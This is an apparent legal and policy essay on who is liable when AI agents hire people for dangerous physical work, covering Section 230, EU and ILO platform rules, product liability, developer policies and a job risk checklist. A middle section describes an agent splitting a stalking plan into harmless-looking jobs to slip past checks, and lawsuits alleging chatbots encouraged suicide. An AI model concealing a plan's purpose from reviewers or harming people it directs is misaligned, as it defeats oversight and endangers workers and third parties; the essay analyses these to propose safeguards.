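Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives an American platform a stronger defence than its own terms of service do. Courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress was responding partly to a New York decision that had exposed a service to liability because it moderated its users' posts. A platform therefore does not lose the immunity by screening posts, and a separate part of the section protects it when it removes objectionable material in good faith.

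Section 230 would probably defeat a claim by the roof worker that the platform should have taken the post down, because deciding what to publish is a publisher's job. *Doe v. MySpace* (2008) involved a 14-year-old girl who was sexually assaulted by a man she had met on the site. A federal appeals court rejected the claim that the site should have done more to check ages and keep adults away from children.

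*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) shows where the immunity stops. Internet Brands owned Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men used it to find women, lured them to fake auditions in Florida, and drugged and raped them. One victim sued the company for failing to warn users, alleging that it had known about the men by August 2010, months before they attacked her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let her claim proceed. The company could have warned users without removing or editing their posts, so the claim did not treat it as a publisher. The court did not decide whether California law required a warning.

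The same court read that decision narrowly in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which adult men raped a boy they had met through a dating app. The general possibility of harm to users did not require the app to warn them. The platform's knowledge is therefore crucial. If the roof worker was the first to be hurt, the platform will say it knew only that some jobs are dangerous. If another worker had fallen a month earlier and told the platform that this company's agent sends untrained people up ladders, the case looks more like *Internet Brands*. Even then, the platform could answer that the danger came through posts on its own site, whereas the men in Florida were a threat independent of anything on Model Mayhem.

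Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for other people's content. If the platform's own software rewrote a vague request for photographs as an order to climb, the platform would have helped to create the instruction. The section also allows some regulation of bookings. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule that barred home-rental sites from processing bookings for unregistered properties, because the rule applied to the transactions, not the listings. A state could probably bar a marketplace from taking payment for roof work that no human had reviewed.

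### The European Union's Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) regulates "digital labour platforms". A business is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly by electronic means and at the recipient's request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or to make or support decisions that significantly affect them.

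A marketplace for AI agents might dispute the last two points. The directive's preamble excludes sites that only advertise requests for work or show who is available. RentAHuman also takes bookings, holds money and settles disputes. It could still argue that the automated system that chooses the worker belongs to the client. But a platform that automatically ranks workers in search results or blocks their accounts uses its own system, so the directive would probably cover most such marketplaces.

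The directive's best-known rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts indicate control and direction, the law presumes that the worker is employed unless the platform proves otherwise, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains. The presumption concerns the worker's relationship with the platform, so it is hard to apply when somebody else's software gives the orders. If the property company's agent set the deadline and told the worker to climb, the platform would reply that it had not directed the work.

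Several of the other rules depend on whether the person is an employee. In the directive, "person performing platform work" means anyone who works through a platform, while "platform worker" means only someone with an employment relationship.

The human oversight requirements cover both groups. A platform must have enough competent staff to supervise its automated systems, and those staff must have the authority to override them. The platform must evaluate the effects of those systems at least every two years. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

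The safety rules cover only employees. A platform must assess whether its automated systems expose them to risks of accidents, psychosocial harm or physical strain, and take suitable preventive measures. It may not use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A self-employed roof worker would therefore be entitled to have a human decide whether to close their account, but not to an assessment of whether the system could endanger their life. This limit follows older European safety law, which also mainly protects employees, but it excludes the people AI agents are most likely to hire. Even for an employee, the assessment might miss the main danger, because it covers the platform's systems and not the deployer's agent.

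Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several were clearly going to be late. The Czech Republic had published a draft law, but *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected start date for its key provisions. In Germany, no draft had appeared by late September, when the upper house asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. Digital Policy Alert lists the directive as "implemented" on 2 December, but that date is the deadline and does not show that any particular country had complied. The delay matters because an injured worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company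 and has to rely on national law.

### The new international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work, on 12 June 2026. It covers pay, safety and health, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

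ILO Convention No. 193 has a wider scope than the European safety rules. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) states that the convention applies to all digital labour platforms and to their workers whatever their legal status, including the self-employed. A country that ratified it could therefore not exclude the roof worker simply because the worker is called a contractor.

Adoption of the convention does not by itself place any obligation on platforms. *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (Ius Laboris, 2026) notes that governments must still decide whether to ratify it. Those that do must then put it into national law. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and many countries never ratify the ones they voted for. For now, the convention is mostly useful to governments that are drafting a law and deciding whom it should cover.

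### Whether platforms should do the checking

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. There is a good case that this is the platform. A marketplace can build a filter once and apply it to every deployer, including careless ones that would never build their own. It can see earlier workers' complaints about an account, which a new worker cannot. It also holds the money, so it can stop a job before anyone has a reason to start.

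The platform is sometimes the only party anyone can find. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* points out that the client may be an agent built by an anonymous developer, running on servers in another country and paying in cryptocurrency.

The main argument for treating platforms as mere intermediaries is that they cannot see everything that makes a job dangerous. A post for "photographs of the storm damage" does not reveal that the only view is from the ridge, and an agent can split a job so that each part looks harmless. Deployers might also check less carefully if they thought the platform was checking for them. Strict screening would block some harmless jobs that workers want, and might drive the dangerous ones to messaging apps, where nobody screens them. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 18 posts already directed workers off the site for contact or payment.

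Platforms also worry that checking jobs for safety will make them look like employers. I think they exaggerate this risk. A platform that refuses to publish a dangerous job is not directing how workers do the safe ones, so the refusal is poor evidence of control over the work. A platform that promises safety checks and then neglects them does take a legal risk, but it can reduce that risk by accurately describing what it checks.

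The objections justify limiting the platform's duty but not eliminating it. A platform should be responsible for dangers that are apparent from the job post or that someone has reported to it. The deployer should be responsible for dangers that only someone who knows the site could discover.

### The minimum checks

A platform that lets AI agents hire people for physical work should do at least five things.

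- It should check the deployer's legal name and address before an account can hire. RentAHuman gives each agent an identifier derived from a cryptographic key, which proves that two messages came from the same account but not who owns it. Its rival Human Pages lets agents verify a web domain, but its extra trust badges are optional and make no difference to access, according to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*.

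- It should tell workers when software is hiring them. RentAHuman's servers already record which channel each post came through, so the platform could generate the label itself instead of trusting the poster. It would benefit too. As the law firm Fenwick notes in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, a platform that knows it is dealing with software can pass its terms on to the human behind it.

- It should screen posts for danger to the worker as well as for fraud, and hold risky ones until a human has read them. After each request, RentAHuman's interface tells the agent which request to make next. The same field could ask whether the job involves heights, traffic or electricity, and refuse to continue without an answer.

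- It should arrange injury cover that pays without proof of fault. Since January 2025, Singapore has required ride-hailing and delivery platforms to insure their workers for the same work-injury compensation that employees get. A marketplace could buy one policy for all its jobs and add the premium to each booking.

- It should give workers a way to report danger to a person who can suspend the job. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has a "Report this HIT" link for tasks that break its *Acceptable Use Policy*. RentAHuman lets an agent that dislikes the photographs freeze the payment, and a worker who dislikes the roof should be able to freeze the deadline just as easily.

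Platforms may be tempted to leave out the reporting line, because after *Internet Brands* a platform is easier to sue if it knows about a specific danger, and each report gives it that knowledge. Legislatures should remove that temptation by making the reporting line compulsory and having courts treat a platform as knowing what it would have learned from a working line.

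## What the developer owes the worker

The worker has no contract with either of the technology firms in the roof job, but could still sue them for negligence, claiming that a firm designed its software carelessly, or for product liability, claiming that the software was defective. A strict product liability claim can succeed even if the firm took all reasonable care.

Both claims are worth considering in California, because the presumption that protects people who hire contractors does not extend to companies that only make the tools. A developer may also have more money than a small landlord.

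### Designs that encourage danger

Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour on the night of 10 September 2015, according to the lawsuit that followed. She was using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which put a user's speed on a photo or video, and had told her passengers she wanted to reach 100 and post it. Maynard was badly hurt. He and his wife sued McGee, and they sued Snap, the company behind the app, for negligent design.

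In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia rejected a lower court's view that a manufacturer owes no duty to people injured by someone else's deliberate misuse of its product. A manufacturer must use reasonable care in choosing between possible designs to reduce the risks it can reasonably foresee. Misuse matters to that duty only because it may make a risk harder to foresee. The court did not find Snap liable. It sent the case back without deciding whether the chain of causation had been broken by the crime of the driver, McGee, or by her disregard of a pop-up warning not to "Snap and drive".

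Georgia's courts judge a design by weighing its dangers against its usefulness. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether people can avoid it, and what a safer design would cost. For the firm that sold the property company its agent, the obvious safer design is to require a named person's approval before the software hires anyone for physical work. The firm could also have made the agent refuse jobs at height.

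The firm would answer that Snap's filter rewarded one dangerous activity, whereas a hiring tool is useful for thousands of harmless ones. The distinction is fair, and a jury would probably not condemn the hiring tool itself. But it does not justify omitting the approval step, which would barely have affected the harmless jobs.

Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, would probably not help the firm either. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another case about the Speed Filter, the Ninth Circuit held that the immunity did not apply because the parents were suing over Snap's own design. A firm whose software wrote the job post would find it even harder to argue that the harm came from somebody else's content.

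### Whether an AI agent is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and American law is unclear on whether software is one. Georgia's statute covers "personal property sold as new property", which poorly describes an agent that a landlord rents by the month.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A developer would argue that an instruction to climb a roof is not a product either. The worker should answer that the defect lay in how the software worked, because it could hire people without anyone's approval.

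A ruling about Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, supports that answer. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of such conversations, and his mother sued. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

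OpenAI faces a growing number of similar suits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had broken its terms of use. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in San Francisco in October. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

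Most of these suits concern psychological harm, but one concerns a practical instruction. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a couple allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

In all these cases, the person harmed had been using the chatbot. The roof worker never used the property company's agent, and may not have known that software wrote the job post. This makes the worker a bystander, as Maynard was. A bystander has not accepted the developer's terms and cannot have misused its product, but the developer can argue that it had no relationship with them.

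A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes closer to testing that argument. In it, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The roof worker would have an easier case in one respect, because the fall did not result from a third party's crime.

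Legislatures could settle whether AI is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would class the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Herbosch argues that AI already resembles ordinary products in most respects. He would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. That would help injured people, because those who claim a manufacturing defect generally don't have to propose a better design.

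### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble confirms that this includes software running in the cloud. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, even if they neither bought nor used it. The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a worker could claim for a diagnosed trauma disorder but not for merely being upset.

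The new rules apply to products first supplied or put into service on or after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the accident happens. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day covered by neither the new rules nor the old ones from 1985. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. If the property company's agent went on sale in October 2026 and never changed much, the 1985 rules would govern even a fall in 2028. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover software at all. Britain has the same problem, because its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on them.

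Updates can bring older software under the new rules because, according to the preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. Unless product-safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse. Adding a hiring tool to an agent that used to answer tenants' emails would seem to qualify, though fixing a bug would not.

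Suppose the house is in Lyon, the new rules cover the agent, and France has put them into national law. The worker has to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the fall. That is ordinarily very difficult for someone who has never seen the software. Under the directive, a worker with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the evidence is still too technical for the worker to prove the case, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the worker has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

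The agent's developer could be liable for the whole product, and the model's developer for a defective component. But the model's developer has a defence if the defect came from the way the other firm designed the agent. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the worker can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A property company that built an agent for its own use would count as the manufacturer.

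The developers could not use a contract to escape this liability to the worker. The property company's failure to supervise its agent would not reduce what they owed the worker, although a court could reduce the award because the worker chose to climb.

A developer's best defence may be that information, not a product, hurt the worker. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also excludes information from product liability. The worker would again have to argue that the missing approval step was a defect in the software itself.

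The directive does not help a worker prove that a deployer was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a claim against the property company would depend on each country's rules.

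### Whether a developer could have foreseen the job

The model's developer will argue that it cannot foresee every job its users might post. American product liability law partly supports this argument. A company that supplies a sound, general-purpose component is not usually liable for a dangerous product that someone else makes from it, such as a badly designed ladder made from a steelmaker's steel, unless the company played a substantial part in designing that product.

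Hiring people is now a known use of AI models. Anthropic lists a Taskrabbit tool for Claude, RentAHuman supplies software that connects agents to its marketplace, and Andon Labs has written publicly about Luna's mistakes. A developer could reasonably have expected some agent to offer someone a dangerous job.

A developer also doesn't have to foresee each job, because the cost of a safeguard can be weighed against the risk across all of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that an agent posts 100 jobs and one is as dangerous as the roof job, with an expected loss of $600, or an average of $6 per job. If a manager who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to read each post, the approval step costs $1 per job. Even though 99 of the jobs are harmless, leaving out that step is careless if managers would catch more than one in six of the dangerous ones.

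A developer may also learn about dangers after it releases the software. *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Maynards alleged Snap had gathered information about how people used the filter and could update it remotely. A firm that hosts an AI model may be in a similar position. If its logs showed agents repeatedly sending people up ladders, it would struggle to argue that a later fall was unforeseeable. But some business customers' contracts stop the developer from keeping their data, so it could know less than Snap allegedly did.

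The case is strongest against whoever gave the agent the ability to hire. If the agent's developer had advertised it for arranging repairs, the developer could hardly claim it was unforeseeable that the agent would hire someone to go on a roof. It would have a better defence if the property company itself had connected the agent to RentAHuman. But RentAHuman wrote the connecting software, so a platform can be a developer too. The worker could argue that this software was defective because it did not request information about hazards. In California, AB 316 would stop all of these firms from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

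### What developers tell their models

Developers' own documents may help show what they foresaw. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It has Claude take instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on the model, and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, but it should still behave decently towards those people and not harm or deceive them on a client's behalf. Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want without breaking the safety codes that protect other people.

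If a worker messaged an agent built on Claude to say that a roof was too wet to work on, the agent should take the danger seriously, but it would not have to obey if the worker told it to cancel the job. Anthropic also lists protections for users that businesses cannot switch off, such as referring them to emergency services when a life is at risk, but a hired worker may not count as a user. Anthropic could easily extend these protections to anyone Claude directs in the physical world.

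OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in December 2025, has a similar order of authority. OpenAI wants its models to warn users who seem about to do something physically dangerous to themselves or others. It also asks models that act as agents to limit the side effects of their actions and check with the user when unsure. These instructions could have prevented the roof job, but OpenAI wrote the one about danger for a conversation with a user, not for a model giving orders to a stranger.

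The companies' usage policies, which bind customers, are more specific about hiring. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review such decisions, but only in consumer-facing products. Both companies were probably more worried about unfair rejections than about workers being injured in falls, and an odd job that pays $60 may not count as employment.

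A worker's lawyer could try to use these documents as evidence of the standard of care, but they would not settle it. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle relied on the store's staff manual. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the manual did not define ordinary care, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. If a company's own rules defined ordinary care, companies would have a reason to write weaker ones.

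A document like Anthropic's constitution is probably weaker evidence of the standard of care than a staff manual, since developers cannot yet train a model to follow every instruction reliably. It is more useful as evidence of what the developer foresaw. A company that tells customers to have a human review hiring decisions must have thought about what could go wrong without that review. The developer will reply that the property company broke the rule, but Snap had also warned people not to use its app while driving. A written rule is a poor substitute for an approval step that the developer could have built cheaply.

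### Why software vendors rarely pay

Firms that sell workplace software have so far paid for very little of the harm it does to workers. The law professor Elizabeth Tippett explains why in *The HR Software Loophole* (2026), which Das Acevedo reviews in *AI at Work* (2026). Many employment statutes cover employers but seldom their software suppliers. A 1981 Supreme Court decision makes it hard for an employer that loses a discrimination case to recover part of the damages from anyone else. Workers usually have no contract with the vendor, and the employer's contract often limits the vendor's liability. Courts also reject many negligence claims for purely financial losses.

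Tippett writes mainly about unpaid wages and discrimination, but the roof worker has a broken leg. Because that is not a purely financial loss, the worker avoids the obstacle that defeats many negligence claims against vendors. Most American states also let a defendant who pays damages for an injury seek a share from others who were at fault. But the property company's contract with its supplier may well cap that share, and the worker would then put more pressure on the developer by suing it directly.

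Tippett wants judges to change existing doctrines instead of waiting for new statutes. One judge has already found a way to apply discrimination law to a vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

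In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. "Agent" here is the legal term and refers to the company, not its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. She did not find in either decision that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

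Lin's reasoning depends on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so the roof worker could not rely on it directly. But her reasoning makes it harder for a vendor to claim that it only supplies a tool. Software that chooses a worker, sets the deadline and gives the orders does far more of a manager's job than software that sorts applications. In most states, a company that takes on a task for someone else can also owe a duty of care to third parties if its carelessness makes them less safe. The roof worker's lawyer could argue that the agent's developer took on a dispatcher's job.

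### Proposals in Congress

Senior figures in and around the Trump administration have argued that existing liability law would do more for AI safety than new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents address who must pay for harm caused by AI agents or how careful their developers have to be.

Several members of Congress want to write developers' duties into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

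The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections.

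That description of the liability rule fits an AI agent that hacks into a stranger's computer better than one that offers a stranger $60 for a job. The roof worker agreed to the job, so a developer would dispute that posting it was an action "against" anyone. The bill is also aimed at frontier models, the most advanced ones, so it might not cover the smaller firm that sold the agent, even though that firm could most easily have added an approval step. If the sponsors want to protect people like the roof worker, the final text should cover injuries to anyone an AI agent hires and apply to whoever supplies the hiring tool.

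## Checking a job for physical danger before posting it

An approval step protects a worker only if whoever approves the job knows what to look for. Work-safety regulators already have a method for this, the risk assessment, in which an employer writes down what could hurt people and what it will do about it. Most of the method applies to AI agents, but it needs one addition because someone who accepts a one-hour job from an app may not know what the work is for, as employees usually do.

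An agent or its deployer should take these steps in order:

1. State the purpose of the whole plan, including any other jobs in it.
2. List the hazards of the place, the task, the travel, the weather and other people.
3. Remove each hazard or find a safer method, before relying on equipment or warnings.
4. Check that the worker is competent to do the job.
5. Tell the worker about every known risk.
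6. Confirm that insurance would pay if the worker got hurt.
7. Post the job, send it to a human, or refuse it.

### The purpose of the job

On 25 March 2024 Loletha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, went to a house in South Charleston, Ohio, to collect a package. Fraudsters had been phoning William Brock, the 81-year-old who lived there, with threats and demands for $12,000, supposedly to get a relative out of jail. Brock thought Hall was part of the plot and shot her six times. AP's *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* (2026) reports that she was unarmed and knew nothing about the calls. A jury convicted him of murder in January 2026, and Law&Crime reports a sentence of 21 years to life. The authorities have not caught the fraudsters. Fortune (2024) reported that Uber banned the account used to send Hall there.

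A request to collect a package would not have alerted a filter or Hall to the danger. The job was dangerous because of what Brock believed about the person coming to his door, and only the fraudsters knew what he believed.

A checklist won't stop fraudsters, but it can help an honest deployer, whose agent could create a similar danger by leaving something out. If the property company's agent sent someone to fetch a dehumidifier that the tenant thought was his own, the worker would walk into a dispute they didn't know about. Even on the roof job, a tenant who hasn't been told about the photographs will see a stranger putting up a ladder beside the bedroom window. The agent should therefore tell the worker the reason for the visit and tell the people at the address who is coming. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that an agent's actions can harm people who have never dealt with it, so those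 people need their own channels for notice and complaint.

The worker also needs to know that the client is real. In December 2025 Uber settled a lawsuit over the murder of one of its drivers during an attempted carjacking. According to Mealey's *Parties Settle In Suit Alleging Uber Breached Duty Of Care* (2025), the two attackers had signed up with false details, a prepaid phone and a gift card minutes before Uber matched them with the driver.

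### Jobs split into harmless-looking parts

An AI agent can conceal a job's purpose by dividing up the work. JURIST describes an agent whose user wants to know someone's entire daily routine. It hires one person to note when the target leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address the target visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside another address at night. Each job would probably pass a check on its own, but together they amount to stalking. The workers are in some danger too, since the person watching a house at night may meet whoever lives in it.

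Splitting a job into separate tasks can also make innocent work more dangerous. The property company's agent might hire one person to deliver a ladder and lean it against the house, and another to climb it an hour later. The first worker would not know that anyone would climb it, and the second would not know who had set it up. One contractor might switch the electricity back on while another was working on the wiring. A driver could accept six errands from the same agent, each with a reasonable deadline, and be exhausted by the last.

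The deployer has to check the agent's overall plan as well as each job post. The agent should keep one record per goal, listing each job's address, time, worker, and dependencies. Before posting a new job, the software compares it with the others on the record. A human should review the jobs if two overlap at one address, if a worker's safety depends on something another worker did, or if several concern the same person. The record should include work the agent passes to other agents, since otherwise it could avoid the check by subcontracting.

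Businesses sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A mystery shopper's visit fails if the shop knows about it, and a company looking for new premises may not want its rivals to find out. In most such cases the worker needs to know only what affects safety, while the approver sees the rest. But if somebody at the address might object to the worker's presence and the deployer won't mention it, the agent should not post the job.

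### Listing the hazards

For the roof job, the list might look like this:

- *Place:* a two-storey drop, a sloping roof, possibly rotten boards, and a power line to the house.
- *Task:* climbing a ladder, then walking on a slope while looking at a phone screen.
- *Travel:* storm debris on the roads, and a ladder tied to a car that was not made to carry one.
- *Weather:* wet shingles, leftover wind, and the time at which it gets dark.
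- *Other people:* an unsuspecting tenant, perhaps a dog, and anyone below if the worker drops something.

AI agents should be good at checking a job for danger. In a few seconds an agent can look up the forecast, the time of sunset and the company's repair records, which a busy manager might not do. But it cannot feel a loose rung or smell gas, so its list of hazards should include what it does not know. If the company has no recent report on the roof, the agent should treat the roof as unsound until someone has checked it.

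A language model can also list forty hazards for a task as simple as making tea, and nobody will read a list that long. The model should pick out the few that could put this worker in hospital and explain how that would happen.

### Removing the danger first

Regulators rank precautions in a "hierarchy of controls". In the version from America's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the best option is to eliminate the hazard, for example by asking the insurer whether photographs from the ground would do. Substitution, such as using a drone or a camera on a long pole, ranks second. Engineering controls, such as guardrails or a mobile lifting platform, rank third. Administrative controls, which include training, warnings and waiting for the roof to dry, rank fourth, and protective equipment, such as a harness, ranks last.

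Safety measures are ranked by how little they depend on the worker. Keeping workers on the ground prevents falls from height, however tired or inexperienced they are. A harness works only if there is something sound to attach it to and the worker knows how to wear it. Warnings rank near the bottom, though they are the easiest precaution for software that works by writing messages.

Substitute methods have their own hazards. A drone can fall on someone, and in the United States anyone who flies one commercially needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agent should run the new method through the same checks as the old one.

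#### Paying people to accept the risk

Extra pay is not in the hierarchy. In the summer of 2025 the delivery company Glovo offered its couriers in Italy a bonus for working in the heat. *The heat and the long working summer* (Casadei, 2025) reports that the bonus was 2% for temperatures between 32 and 36 degrees, 4% between 36 and 40, and 8% above that. Glovo said the money was to help with the cost of water, sunscreen and rehydration salts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The union CGIL replied that "no compensation can justify working in conditions of extreme risk", as quoted in L'Unione Sarda's *“Hot bonus”, Glovo backtracks*. Glovo suspended the scheme on 3 July, as Reuters reported in *Glovo suspends contested heatwave bonus for couriers in Italy* (Pollina, 2025).

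There are some arguments for the bonus. It was worth only a few cents a delivery, so it is unlikely to have tempted many people out, and it left couriers who would have worked anyway slightly better off. Economists since Adam Smith have expected dangerous jobs to pay more. The company argued in court that no rider had to work in the hottest hours, that nobody lost anything by staying offline, and that 75% of deliveries took place in the evening.

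But the bonus did not make the work safer, and it was largest when the danger was greatest. In an order of 18 August from the Tribunale di Milano (2025), Judge Antonio Lombardi found that Italian safety law protects riders even if they are self-employed, because the platform organises their work. Accounts of his ruling on the money differ. Staffieri (2025), in *Salute e sicurezza sul lavoro*, writes that he declared the bonus unlawful because it encouraged people to ride at the hottest times. Casadei reports that the court made Glovo pay riders 30 cents more per delivery above 25 degrees, which Staffieri describes as a contribution towards water. If Staffieri is right, this payment differs from the bonus because it covers a cost and, being flat, does not make a 41-degree afternoon more profitable than a 26-degree one.

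A year later Milan used a measure higher up the hierarchy. Comune di Milano's *Misure urgenti per la tutela della salute e della sicurezza dei lavoratori* (2026) is a mayor's order to protect bicycle couriers from extreme heat. It restricted deliveries between 12.30 and 16.00, and riders complained that they would starve, according to il Giornale's *Il Comune frena i rider. Consegne limitate nelle ore più roventi* (2026). In Spain, labour inspectors proposed fining Glovo for keeping couriers on the streets during a heat alert that same week (Catalan News' *Labor Inspectorate proposes fine for Glovo for keeping couriers on streets* (2026)).

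The Milan riders reasonably objected that workers lose income when a company removes a hazard by cancelling the work. A deployer can fix this cheaply by paying in full whenever it or the worker calls off a job for safety. The roof worker would have had much less reason to climb if they had known the $60 was guaranteed.

AI agents could easily recreate the heat bonus by accident. An agent that gets no applicants at $60 may try $90 and then $150. If people were refusing because the job was on a wet roof, the higher price would attract the person who most needed $150, who may be the least able to refuse. An agent should never raise the price of a physical job until it has checked why nobody wanted the job. Paying more for skill or awkward hours is fine once the precautions are in place.

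### The roof job in numbers

A deployer may still wonder whether using the drone instead of the climber is worth an extra $190. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the resulting loss. The formula came from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. Nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Hand weighed the burden of keeping a bargee on board against the chance that the barge would break away and the damage that would follow, and decided that the owner should have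 had someone aboard during working hours.

For the roof job, P can start from official statistics. American roofers suffered 48.7 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, against 3.3 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. Most of these deaths are the relevant kind. In 2022, falls, slips and trips accounted for 90 out of 105, the trade magazine Roofing Contractor reports. A full-time worker does 2,000 hours a year in these statistics, so the risk per hour is

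48.7 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 2.4 in 10 million.

For L, American regulators use the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one death, which is the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024. Multiplying that figure by a roofer's hourly risk of death gives an expected loss of about $3.34 per hour of work.

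Most falls do not kill anyone. The department values a moderate injury, which could include a simple broken leg, at 4.7% of the value of a life, or about $644,000. If I assume 20 such injuries for every death, the expected loss nearly doubles to $6.47 an hour.

An untrained person on a wet roof is in far more danger than the average roofer, who has some training and spends part of the working day on the ground. Nobody has measured how much more, so the table shows several possibilities for one hour on the roof. The last column uses the factor of three from the Sizewell B inquiry as a rough guide to gross disproportion.

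| Danger compared with a roofer's average hour | Expected loss, deaths only | Expected loss, deaths and injuries | Careless to refuse the $190 drone under Hand's formula? | Drone required as "reasonably practicable"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $3 | $6 | No | No |
| 10 times | $33 | $65 | No | Yes, just |
| 50 times | $167 | $324 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 times | $334 | $647 | Yes | Yes |

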